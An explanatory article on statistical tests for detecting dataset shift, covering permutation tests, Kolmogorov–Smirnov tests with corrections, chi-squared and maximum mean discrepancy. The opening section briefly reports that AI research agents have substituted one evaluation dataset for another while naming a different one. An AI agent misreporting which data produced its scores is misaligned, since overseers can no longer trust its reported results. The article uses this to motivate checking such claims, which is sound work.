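# Statistical tests for detecting dataset shift: how they compare, and how they can check which evaluation set was used

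## What a test for dataset shift decides

Dataset shift is a difference between the distributions behind two datasets. A distribution is the source that produces the items, such as a hospital with its patients and scanner, or the customers of one shop. A tester can't observe distributions directly, so they use the two datasets to judge whether both plausibly came from the same source. Engineers ask this about the data that reach a deployed model, because a model that did well on last year's inputs can do badly on this year's without producing an error message. The same question arises when an AI research agent reports a score, because the evaluation set it names (the claimed set) may not be the one on which it computed the score (the used set). Researchers have documented agents substituting one dataset for another.

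The reference sample is the dataset that serves as the standard, and the comparison sample is the dataset that may have shifted. Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for quantifying dataset similarity*, point out that one can view a dataset either as a collection of points or as a sample from an underlying distribution. A shift detector needs the second view, because two datasets with no item in common can still come from the same distribution. If p is the distribution behind the reference sample and q is the distribution behind the comparison sample, the null hypothesis is p = q and the alternative is p ≠ q. A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether the data would be unusual enough under p = q to reject that hypothesis.

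### An example with eggs

Suppose a shopkeeper buys eggs from one farm and suspects that the latest box came from another. She weighs four eggs from an old box (58, 60, 61 and 63 grams) and four from the new one (62, 65, 66 and 68 grams). The new eggs are 4.75 grams heavier on average.

That gap does not yet prove a shift, because two samples from one source almost never match exactly. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) shows this for a measure of distance between distributions that political scientists use. Even if 500 citizens and 50 elected representatives came from identical distributions of opinion, the measured distance between the two groups would nearly always be above zero. A distance cannot be negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling as signed differences would. The shopkeeper therefore needs to know how large a gap chance alone tends to produce.

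A permutation test gives her that baseline. If both boxes came from one farm, the labels "old" and "new" are unrelated to weight, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight eggs into two groups of four were equally likely. She works out the gap for each and finds that 4 of the 70 give a gap of 4.75 grams or more in either direction, so her p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability that the test statistic (here the gap) would be at least as large as observed if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so 0.057 does not mean a 5.7% chance that the boxes share a farm. The significance level is the cut-off the tester fixes before seeing the data, usually 5%. At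 that level the shopkeeper just fails to reject the null hypothesis.

The false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is how often a test reports a shift when there is none. Only 2 of the 70 ways to divide these eight eggs have a p-value below 0.05: the four lightest against the four heaviest, and the same split with the boxes swapped. If the boxes come from the same farm, her false alarm rate is 2 in 70, or about 2.9%, which is under the 5% she allowed.

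Power is how often a test detects a real shift, and it depends heavily on sample size. With three eggs from each box, there are only 20 ways to divide the six eggs into two groups of three, so the smallest p-value she can get is 2/20, or 0.10. At the 5% level, the test therefore has no power, however much the two boxes differ.

No such simple count exists for images, so researchers measure power by experiment. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew two samples from distributions known to differ and measured how often a test rejected p = q. They measured the false alarm rate by drawing both samples from the same distribution. One of their tests detected a shift towards poorer-quality retinal photographs in 16% of draws with 10 images per sample, 73% with 30 and all draws with 100.

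### Reshuffling, and when it is fair

Ernst (2004), in *Permutation Methods*, traces exact inference by permutation to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. Fisher's successors have computers, but even a computer cannot list every division of 200 images into two hundreds. Software draws a random selection of reshuffles, B of them, and recomputes the statistic each time. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use the standard formula:

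p-value = (1 + number of reshuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the arrangement that the tester observed, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. With 999 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001. Some software leaves out the 1 and can return a p-value of exactly zero, even though a true p-value of zero is impossible. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that this omission often raises the false alarm rate as well. With the formula as written, whenever p = q, the chance of a p-value at or below the significance level is no greater than that level. This holds for any statistic that the tester fixed beforehand, such as a difference of averages or a neural network's score, which is why many otherwise unrelated tests use permutation.

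The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the items does not change their joint distribution under the null hypothesis. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the permutation test as a general test of exchangeability, with the comparison of two samples as one use of it.

Clustered data violate the condition. If all four eggs in the new box came from one large hen, they would resemble each other because they share a hen, and the p-value could be small even though the farm had not changed. The same is true of image patches from one microscope slide or frames from one video. Greenland and colleagues point out that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions and does not identify which one failed. When the clusters are known, the usual remedy is to reshuffle whole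 clusters, such as slides, and keep the items within each cluster together.

### Four kinds of shift in one set of images

So far p and q have described a single measurement. Most datasets in machine learning have inputs, x, and labels, y, and a shift can affect the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images that Koch and colleagues used, can illustrate the main types of shift. It holds 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Each input is a small patch of a slide, labelled by whether it contains tumour.

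| Type of shift | What changes | Example with the tissue patches | Can the images alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs; the label that goes with a given input stays the same | The comparison sample comes from a sixth hospital with a different stain | Yes |
| Label shift | The proportions of the labels; the look of each class stays the same | Tumour patches fall from half of the sample to a tenth | Yes, since tumour and healthy tissue look different |
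| Subgroup shift | Only the mix of groups that the reference sample already contains | All patches come from one of the five hospitals | Yes, over a whole sample |
| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and labels | Pathologists adopt a stricter definition of tumour and relabel the same patches | No, unless the inputs change too |

The types overlap. A sample from a single hospital is a subgroup shift, and it is also a covariate shift if pathologists everywhere label by the same rule. Subgroup shift differs from the other types because every item is typical; Koch and colleagues define it as a case where the comparison distribution differs from the reference distribution (p ≠ q) but stays within its range. Their tumour detector was right on 86.0% of patches overall, but on 92.6% from one hospital and 75.9% from another, so the overall figure would badly mislead staff at the weakest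 hospital.

Tests on features can miss concept shift, a change in the rule that links the features to the label. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a simple example in which two features follow the same normal distribution in both datasets and only this rule differs. No test on the features can separate the two datasets, however many items the tester collects. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that some changes of concept also alter the features. A test may then detect the change in the features, but it does not show that the labels have changed their meaning.

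Maia Polo and colleagues put this into an equation. They measure shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they part, and they use the fact that it splits into a sum:

total shift = shift in the inputs + shift in the labels given the inputs

A test on images estimates only the first term on the right, because the second needs labels for both samples. Maia Polo and colleagues set up a separate null hypothesis for each type of shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), the best-known comparison of shift detectors, instead assumes that the comparison sample has no labels and tests only the inputs. Rejecting the narrower hypothesis that the inputs have the same distribution does not identify the type of shift, since a new stain and a drop in tumour cases both change the distribution of images.

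### Whole samples and single items

There is a neighbouring task that is easy to confuse with this one: flagging individual items that look out of place, usually under the name of out-of-distribution detection. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) separates "window-level" detection, where a test compares a batch of observations with a reference dataset, from "sample-level" detection, where each observation gets its own anomaly score. (The word "sample" there means one item, against the usage of most statisticians.)

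Detectors that judge one item at a time miss subgroup shift almost by definition. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) measured this using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and ODIN, a detector that flags an image when a digit classifier has low confidence in its best guess. They set ODIN to pass 95% of ordinary reference images. When the reference data had no 5s and the comparison data were all 5s, ODIN flagged 80% of the comparison images. When they put the 5s back into the reference data and kept the comparison data the same, ODIN flagged 4%, slightly less than the 5% of ordinary digits it flags anyway.

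Each image was normal on its own, but the shift is enormous. If the ten digits were equally common, the chance of drawing 20 random images that are all 5s would be one in 10 to the power of 20. Only the proportions of the digits have shifted, so a detector that looks at one image at a time can't detect the change.

Rabanser and colleagues note that their framework, which tests whole samples, cannot decide whether a given item is in or out of distribution. They also found shifts hard to detect when only a tenth of the images had changed, and suggest that outlier detection may suit that case better.

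### What "no shift detected" means

The shopkeeper's p-value of 0.057 is above her cut-off, so her test detects no shift. This does not show that the eggs come from the same farm. As Greenland and colleagues explain, when a p-value is above 0.05, the null hypothesis is one of many hypotheses that fit the data reasonably well, and it is seldom the one that fits best. The difference that best fits her eight eggs is the 4.75 grams she measured.

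People often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals read statistical results. In research on Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect". Only 13% did so when they saw the same kind of result as a confidence interval, which shows the range of effect sizes that fit the data.

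When a test detects no shift, p and q may be the same, or close enough. But the samples may also have been too small, the difference may have been lost when the data were prepared for the test, or it may lie in the labels. The result is more informative if the same test, with the same number of items, is known to reliably catch a shift of the size that matters. A test with 90% power misses such a shift one time in ten, but the chance that a particular "no shift" result is wrong also depends on how likely a shift was in the first place.

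### The choices a tester makes

The tester must first choose a representation, the form in which the data enter the test: raw pixels, a few compressed features, or the outputs of a model. The test can detect only shifts that remain visible in that representation. Compression maps many different inputs to the same output, so, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, it is easy to construct a shift that compression hides. They guess that such shifts are very rare unless someone creates them deliberately, and they do not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attempts.

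Stolte and colleagues list 118 methods for comparing datasets, in ten classes. For medical images, Koch and colleagues narrowed the field to three families, which also dominate the wider literature on shift detection: Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare one numerical feature at a time; maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features together using the similarities between items; and classifier two-sample tests, which train a model to tell the samples apart.

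The tester has to fix the threshold before seeing the result, and must make it stricter for each test when running many, such as one per feature. Rabanser and colleagues tried sample sizes from 10 to 10,000 comparison images. A larger sample gives a test more power, but also makes it detect more differences that are too small to matter.

A test can detect a real shift without showing that it does any harm. Rabanser and colleagues ran their detectors on MNIST and found a shift between the official training and test sets, which most users treat as a random split. Many of the most suspicious images were 6s, and comparing the 6s in the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training 6s lean slightly to the right, while the test 6s are more open and centred. The split is therefore not random, but when the researchers checked a classifier's accuracy on the suspicious images, they found the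 difference harmless.

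## Testing each feature separately with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

The shopkeeper compared average weights, but two boxes with the same average can still differ. One may hold only medium eggs and the other a mix of small and large ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which dates from the 1930s, compares the whole distribution of one numerical feature between two datasets. For data with many features, testers usually run it on each feature separately and then combine the results.

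### The largest gap between two curves

The empirical cumulative distribution of a sample is a curve that gives, for every value x, the fraction of items at or below x. It starts at 0, steps up at each item and reaches 1 at the largest. If F is the curve of the reference sample and G the curve of the comparison sample, the KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

D = largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

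For the eggs, the largest gap is at 61 grams. Three of the four old eggs weigh that much or less and none of the new ones do, so D = 0.75.

If no two items have the same value, D depends only on the order of the old and new items when they are sorted together. Its distribution under the null hypothesis is therefore the same for eggs, pixels or incomes, and the tester need not assume that the values follow a bell curve or any other shape. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, quote an exact formula for two samples of equal size. For the eggs it gives a p-value of 16/70, or 0.23, above the 0.057 that the shopkeeper got from the averages. Tests that can detect any kind of difference tend to have less power against any particular one.

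For large samples of n and m items there is a simple threshold. The test rejects the null hypothesis when

D > c(α) × √((n + m)/(nm)), where c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2))

and α is the significance level. The threshold comes from an approximation to the p-value. If M = D × √(nm/(n + m)), the chance of a value at least as large as M under the null hypothesis is close to 2 × exp(−2M²). Setting that equal to α and solving for D gives the formula. At the 5% level c(α) is 1.358, and with 1,000 items a side the square root is 0.0447, so a gap of about 0.061 is enough. For a feature with a normal distribution, moving the mean by 0.15 standard deviations produces a gap of that size.

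The approximation 2 × exp(−2M²) is good. Wei and Dudley proved that the true p-value never exceeds it for equal samples of 458 items or more. For equal samples of 4 to 457 items, the true p-value can exceed it by at most 8.4%, so a nominal p-value of 5% is at worst about 5.4%. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, tries to compute an exact p-value when both samples have fewer than 10,000 items and uses the large-sample distribution otherwise. It also reports the value at which the largest gap occurs, which helps explain a rejection.

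### Many features and the Bonferroni correction

A tester who runs 32 KS tests at the 5% level on independent features has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has shifted. The Bonferroni correction divides the level α by the number of tests K, and the tester reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false alarm rate is at most K × α/K = α.

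That argument holds no matter how the features depend on each other. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because they could not make strong assumptions about the dependence between their tests. They compressed images to 32 features in some experiments and used all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit in others. The correction raises the threshold as follows.

| Features tested | Level for each test | Gap needed with 1,000 items a side | Items a side at which a gap of 0.061 is enough |
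|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.085 | about 1,940 |
| 784 | 0.000064 | 0.102 | about 2,810 |

If one feature has a true gap of 0.08 and the others have not changed, a test on that feature alone would usually detect the shift, but the same test as one of 784 would usually miss it. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, describe the loss of power as rapid as the number of features grows. The gap needed to detect a shift increases fastest over the first few features, rising by 0.024 from 1 to 32 features and by only another 0.017 from 32 to 784.

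The Bonferroni correction is more conservative when the features are correlated. With 32 independent features, the actual false alarm rate is 4.9%, almost the full 5%. If the 32 features were identical, they would amount to a single test, and the rate would be 0.16%. Neighbouring pixels are correlated but not identical, so their rate falls between these two.

### Other ways to combine p-values

The Bonferroni correction uses only the smallest p-value. The Dunn–Šidák correction does too, but it assumes the tests are independent, which raises the cut-off only slightly, from 0.00156 to 0.00160 per test for 32 features.

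Other rules use all the p-values. *MATCH* (2026) lists two that, like Bonferroni, are valid under any dependence: twice the ordinary average, and e (about 2.718) times the geometric mean. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that give small p-values much more weight. One is the harmonic mean, which is K divided by the sum of 1/p. Another is the Cauchy combination, which turns each p-value into tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results to get T, and converts T back to a p-value with ½ − arctan(T)/π.

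Two invented cases with 32 features show how differently the rules behave.

| Rule | All 32 p-values are 0.01 | One is 0.001, the other 31 are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (32 × smallest) | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Twice the average | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| e × geometric mean | 0.027 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| Cauchy combination | 0.01 | 0.032 |

The harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination do well in both cases, but their guarantee is weaker. It holds only in the limit as the significance level shrinks towards zero, so the false alarm rate at the 5% level may not be exactly 5%. Most earlier proofs also required the p-values to be nearly independent when they are small. Gui and colleagues extend the guarantee to a broad family of dependence structures, for the harmonic mean and for a truncated version of the Cauchy rule. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests*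 (2025) shows that, in the limit, the harmonic mean's false alarm rate matches the chosen level whatever the dependence among small p-values, while the Cauchy rule's rate is often lower.

Gui and colleagues find that, in the same limit, these rules have more power than Bonferroni only if small p-values tend to occur together and the shift is not confined to very few features. *MATCH* simulated merging 20 p-values from repeated analyses of the same data. The Cauchy rule had the most power, but the Bonferroni-type rule came second, ahead of the harmonic mean.

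A tester with enough computing time can avoid the choice by taking the largest of the K gaps as a single statistic and computing its p-value with a permutation test. The test moves whole items between samples, so the reshuffled data keep the original dependence between features.

### Categories and the chi-squared test

A KS test needs values with an order. Suppose that two sets of 100 animal photographs have these class counts:

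| | Cats | Dogs | Birds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Comparison sample | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100 |

The largest cumulative gap is 0.15 if the tester lists cats first, then dogs, but 0.10 if the tester lists dogs first, then cats. Since the order is arbitrary, the KS statistic means little for these categories.

Pearson's chi-squared test compares the counts directly. The expected count E for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total, which gives 42.5 cats, 32.5 dogs and 25 birds in each row. The statistic adds up (O − E)²/E over all the cells, where O is the observed count:

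X² = 2 × (7.5²/42.5 + 2.5²/32.5 + 5²/25) = 5.03

Under the null hypothesis, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes. With two degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.081, which is not significant at the 5% level. If both samples were twice as large with the same proportions, X² would double to 10.06 and the p-value would fall to 0.0065. The approximation is poor when expected counts are small (a common rule of thumb is at least five in each cell), and a permutation test is then safer. Rabanser and colleagues apply the chi-squared test to a trained classifier's predicted classes, and KS tests to the probabilities it assigns to each class.

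The Bonferroni correction uses only p-values, so it can combine KS tests on a table's numerical columns with chi-squared tests on its categorical ones.

### Changes in how features relate to each other

A large weakness of single-feature tests is that they can't detect a change in how features are related if each feature's own distribution stays the same. For example, suppose height and weight are each rescaled to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the reference sample their correlation is 0.9, so tall people are usually heavy. The comparison sample contains new people from the same source, but with the sign of everyone's rescaled weight reversed. Because a normal distribution centred on zero is symmetric, the distribution of weight doesn't change, and neither does the distribution of height. But the correlation becomes −0.9, and the share of people who are above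 average on both features or below average on both falls from about 86% to 14%.

The null hypothesis of each KS test is true here, since neither feature's own distribution has changed. The tests will therefore reject only at their false alarm rate, however many people are sampled. The same is true of any other test that examines one feature at a time, and no way of combining the p-values can help.

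A KS test on the sum of the two features would easily detect the change. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.95 in the reference distribution and 0.45 in the comparison distribution, and the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is 0.30. But the tester has to choose that sum beforehand, and an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 possible pairs.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, using a simulation with 100 normally distributed features, 87,900 items in the comparison sample and 100 runs per setting. KS tests with Bonferroni caught every shift that moved all the means by 0.01 standard deviations. They also caught every 5% rise in the variances, but missed 95% of the 1% rises. When only the correlations changed, from 0 to between 0.05 and 0.08 for every pair, the tests missed 91% to 99% of the shifts, which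 is about the result that false alarms alone would produce. In a second simulation with 5,000 items, the tests also missed 91% of the smallest shifts in the means. More data can therefore fix the problem for shifts in the means, but detecting changes in the correlations takes a different test.

KS tests can miss concept shift for the same reason, even if the label is one of the columns tested. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed the causal link between one feature and the outcome a classifier predicts. The KS p-values for both variables stayed well above 0.05 at every step, while the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell substantially.

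### Ties, tiny samples and identifiers

The standard KS p-value assumes a continuous feature, in which no two items share a value. Rounded numbers, counts and pixel intensities break that assumption, which makes the p-values too large. For example, for a yes/no feature that is "yes" for half of the items, D is the difference between two proportions. With 1,000 items in each sample, a test meant to allow 5% false alarms rejects when D is about 0.061 or more, but chance produces a difference that large only about 0.7% of the time, so the test loses power. The loss is worse for features that rarely vary, such as a pixel near the edge of an image that is almost always black.

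A permutation test on D removes this bias, and *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) recommends it for small samples and for data that are not continuous. However, it does not correct other problems with the test. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) grouped gamma-ray energies into bins, which created ties. Permutation accounted for the ties but had a higher false alarm rate than the standard test, because the p-values were also biased towards zero, which the ties had partly offset. This second bias grew with the size of the map cells.

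Some researchers use D as a distance, without a p-value. Tonguz and Taschin (2025) do this in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* for traffic at a road junction, which they describe by the share of vehicles in each of eight traffic-light phases. They report that a distance of only 0.02 could raise travel times by about 50% when an AI agent trained on the old traffic controlled the lights. A KS test would need roughly 9,200 items in each sample for a distance of 0.02 to be significant at the 5% level, so a shift can be too small to detect with fewer items and still harm performance.

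Like the shopkeeper's permutation test, a KS test needs at least four items in each sample to reject at the 5% level, as Wei and Dudley note. With exactly four, it rejects only if the two samples don't overlap. A Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to seven items per sample for 32 features and nine for 784. With ten items per sample and 32 features, a maximum gap of 0.8 between the two samples' cumulative distributions is not enough to reject.

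Identifier columns cause the opposite problem. If a shop numbers its orders in sequence, every order number in February is higher than every one in January, so D = 1 even if customers behave as before. Timestamps, row numbers and customer codes can have the same effect. Because Bonferroni uses the smallest p-value, one such column is enough to make the procedure report a shift. In an e-commerce table that Pullu and colleagues studied, two identifier columns had a gap of about 0.20 with or without a real shift, compared with about 0.06 in the column they had deliberately altered. They advise testers to draw both samples in the same way or drop such columns, but they have not yet established whether the sampling or the large number of distinct values caused the gap.

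## Comparing all features at once with maximum mean discrepancy

KS tests missed the change in the height-and-weight example because they never compare whole people. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole items, using a rule for how similar any two of them are. If two samples come from one distribution, items are on average as similar to those in the other sample as to those in their own. If the distributions differ, items are on average more similar to their own sample. MMD measures the excess:

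squared MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the comparison sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

### The kernel and the estimate

The similarity rule is the kernel, k(x, y). Most testers start with the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two items across all their features. The similarity is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Items one bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.61, and items three bandwidths apart have a similarity of 0.01.

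Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the standard estimate for m reference items and n comparison items:

estimate = 1/(m(m−1)) × Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) × Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) × Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums run only over pairs of different items, because each item's similarity to itself is always 1 and would push the estimate up. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true squared MMD. When p = q, the estimates therefore average zero, so some must be negative even though a squared distance cannot be.

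If the bandwidth σ is very small, almost every pair of items counts as dissimilar, and if it is very large, every pair counts as similar. In both cases the three averages are nearly equal, so the measured discrepancy is close to zero. The usual compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of items in the pooled data. A permutation test stays valid because this choice of σ doesn't depend on which sample each item belongs to.

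### A worked example with four points

Let the reference sample be {0, 1} and the comparison sample {2, 3}. With σ = 1, two points at distance d have similarity k = exp(−d²/2), which is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. The four points can be split into two pairs in three ways.

| Split | Similarity within first pair | Similarity within second pair | Average similarity between pairs | Squared MMD |
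|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3}, as observed | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.769 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.645 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.124 |

The three values add up to zero, as the unbiased MMD estimates always do over a full set of reshuffles. The observed split gives the largest value, so its p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible with three splits. Samples this small therefore can't give a significant result at the 5% level. Changing the comparison sample to {1000, 1001} would raise the squared MMD to 1.213 but leave the p-value at 1/3.

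The median heuristic would set σ to 1.5 here and change the observed value to 0.722, so an MMD value is hard to interpret without knowing the kernel and having a baseline. Unlike the KS statistic, the MMD estimate has a distribution under p = q that depends on the data and the kernel. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025) notes that testers now usually set the threshold by permutation, which is faster and more effective than estimating that distribution.

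### Which differences MMD can detect

In the height-and-weight example, the correlation changes from 0.9 to −0.9. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an average similarity of 5/12 within each population and 1/3 between them, so the true squared MMD is 1/6. If the populations were identical, the estimate from 50 people in each sample would exceed 0.03 in fewer than 5% of cases, so a permutation test would almost always detect the change.

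Whether MMD can detect every difference depends on the kernel. If k(x, y) is simply x times y, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the two means, so the test cannot detect any other difference. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but tails of different weight. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that the true MMD is zero only when p = q.

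A formula in Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, shows why. For any kernel that depends only on the difference x − y,

squared MMD = ∫ s(w) × |Φp(w) − Φq(w)|² dw

The function Φp is the characteristic function of p. At each frequency w, it gives the averages of cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) over the distribution. Different distributions have different characteristic functions. The weight s(w) comes from the kernel, and for a Gaussian kernel it is a normal density, which is positive at every frequency. Any difference between p and q therefore makes the integral positive, though it may be very small.

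The method's name comes from an equivalent definition. Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest difference between a function's mean under p and its mean under q, over a class of smooth functions of limited size. They call the function that gives the largest difference the witness function. Up to scale, its value at a point t is the average similarity of t to the reference sample minus the average similarity of t to the comparison sample. For the four points, this difference is 0.73 at 0, zero at 1.5 and −0.73 at 3. A tester who has found a shift can look at the items with the most extreme witness values to see what changed. The KS statistic is also a largest difference in means, but over functions that equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it.

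### The cost of comparing every pair

Two samples of 10,000 items each together contain about 200 million pairs. The estimate uses every pair, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of items. A permutation test can store and reuse the similarities but must add them up again for each reshuffle.

Gretton and colleagues also describe a linear-time version that uses each item only once. It computes a squared MMD from two reference items and two comparison items, repeats this for each subsequent set of four, and averages the results. On three of four datasets, it reached a given rate of missed shifts with far less computation than the full estimate, but it needed much more data. They recommend the full estimate for small samples, where data are scarcer than computing time.

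Random Fourier features also reduce the computation, using the formula with characteristic functions. The tester draws D frequencies at random from s(w) instead of integrating over all of them. For each item, the software computes the cosine and sine of w·x at each frequency, which gives 2D numbers. It averages these numbers over each sample, takes the squared distance between the two lists of averages, and divides by D. With 20,000 items and 500 frequencies, this takes 10 million cosines and as many sines instead of 200 million similarities, and the difference grows with the sample size.

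The four points show how inaccurate the shortcut can be with few frequencies. A frequency of 1 gives 2.18, and a frequency of 3 gives less than 0.001. The average over all frequencies is 1.162, which is the squared MMD with each item's similarity to itself included. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, so halving it takes four times as many frequencies. A fixed set of frequencies also loses the characteristic property, because two different distributions can agree at every frequency the tester drew. The permutation test still controls the false alarm rate, since the draw does not depend on which sample an item belongs to.

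### Why power falls in high dimensions

Reddi and colleagues argue, against a common belief, that kernel tests can work less well when the data have many features. The belief comes partly from the fact that the error in estimating the MMD does not grow with the number of features. But the true MMD can shrink as features are added, which makes it harder for a test to distinguish it from zero.

Suppose the reference distribution has d independent features, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The comparison distribution is the same except that the mean of the first feature is 1. If the tester knew which feature to test, a KS test on that feature would detect the shift equally well for any d. MMD uses distances across all features, so the unchanged ones add noise to every distance.

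The table uses Reddi and colleagues' formula for the true squared MMD and Wei and colleagues' formula for the variance of the estimate. Each sample has 100 items, and the bandwidth is √(2d), close to the median distance. The powers are normal approximations at the 5% level.

| Features | True squared MMD | Standard deviation of the estimate when p = q | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0026 | over 99% |
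| 100 | 0.0030 | 0.00086 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00027 | 30% |

With ten times as many features, the true value is about ten times smaller, but the chance variation is only about three times smaller. So in this example, the sample size has to grow with the square root of the number of features to keep the same power. The linear-time version needs larger samples. In *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) proved that its power against a shift in means approaches 1 if the sample size grows faster than the number of features and the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant.

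The loss of power depends on how the shift changes as features are added. Reddi and colleagues hold the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q constant, at 0.5 in the example, so that the shift becomes neither easier nor harder to detect in principle as d grows. If the means of all d features moved by 1 instead, the divergence would grow to d/2 and the added features would help the test. Gretton and colleagues used a shift of that kind in one experiment and found that power fell only very slowly. Reddi and colleagues point out that a researcher can make power rise, fall or stay level with dimension by choosing the shift. A large number of pixels therefore doesn't by itself make a shift in images hard to detect. A change in brightness across a whole image resembles the case where every mean moves, while a change in one small detail resembles the case where the divergence stays fixed.

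The choice of bandwidth can worsen the loss of power as dimension grows. For the shift in one normal mean, the median heuristic gave the highest power of the bandwidths that Reddi and colleagues tried. For Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, they used a Laplace kernel. There, the median heuristic made the true squared MMD shrink exponentially with dimension, and much larger bandwidths did better. Power still declined with every bandwidth they tried.

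Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of similarity for real images. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a dog and a cat on the same lawn. Wei and colleagues note that a Gaussian kernel on pixels works reasonably well for small, aligned images such as MNIST digits, but would need huge samples to detect a change in the content of natural photographs.

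### Learning a kernel on half of the data

One remedy is to learn the similarity rule, or kernel, from the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, build the kernel from a neural network and train it to maximise the test's power. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, which applies one bandwidth everywhere, the learned kernel can make finer distinctions in some regions of the data than in others.

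The tester splits each sample in two and trains the network on the first part. The training target is an estimate of the ratio

true squared MMD / σ₁

where σ₁ measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample when p and q differ. For large samples, power depends mainly on this ratio times the square root of the sample size. The tester then freezes the network and runs an ordinary permutation test on the second part. The split is essential. A flexible kernel can find accidental differences between any two finite samples, so testing on the training data would produce many false alarms.

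The method requires training time and leaves fewer items for the test. Until recently, it could also waste data when the samples differed in size, because the formula for the ratio assumed equal sizes. For example, a tester with 10,000 reference items and 500 comparison items had to train on equal-sized subsamples. Wei and colleagues derived a version for unequal sizes that uses every item.

### Combining several kernels

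MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, both from 2023, avoid the split by using a fixed collection of kernels, typically with a range of bandwidths. MMDAgg runs a test with each kernel and reports a shift if any of them exceeds its threshold. It uses a second set of reshuffles to set the thresholds so that the overall false alarm rate stays at the chosen level. This loses less power than a Bonferroni correction because the reshuffles account for the tendency of tests with similar bandwidths to give similar results. MMD-FUSE rescales the MMD values from all the kernels and combines them into one number, a soft version of their maximum, then runs a single permutation test on it.

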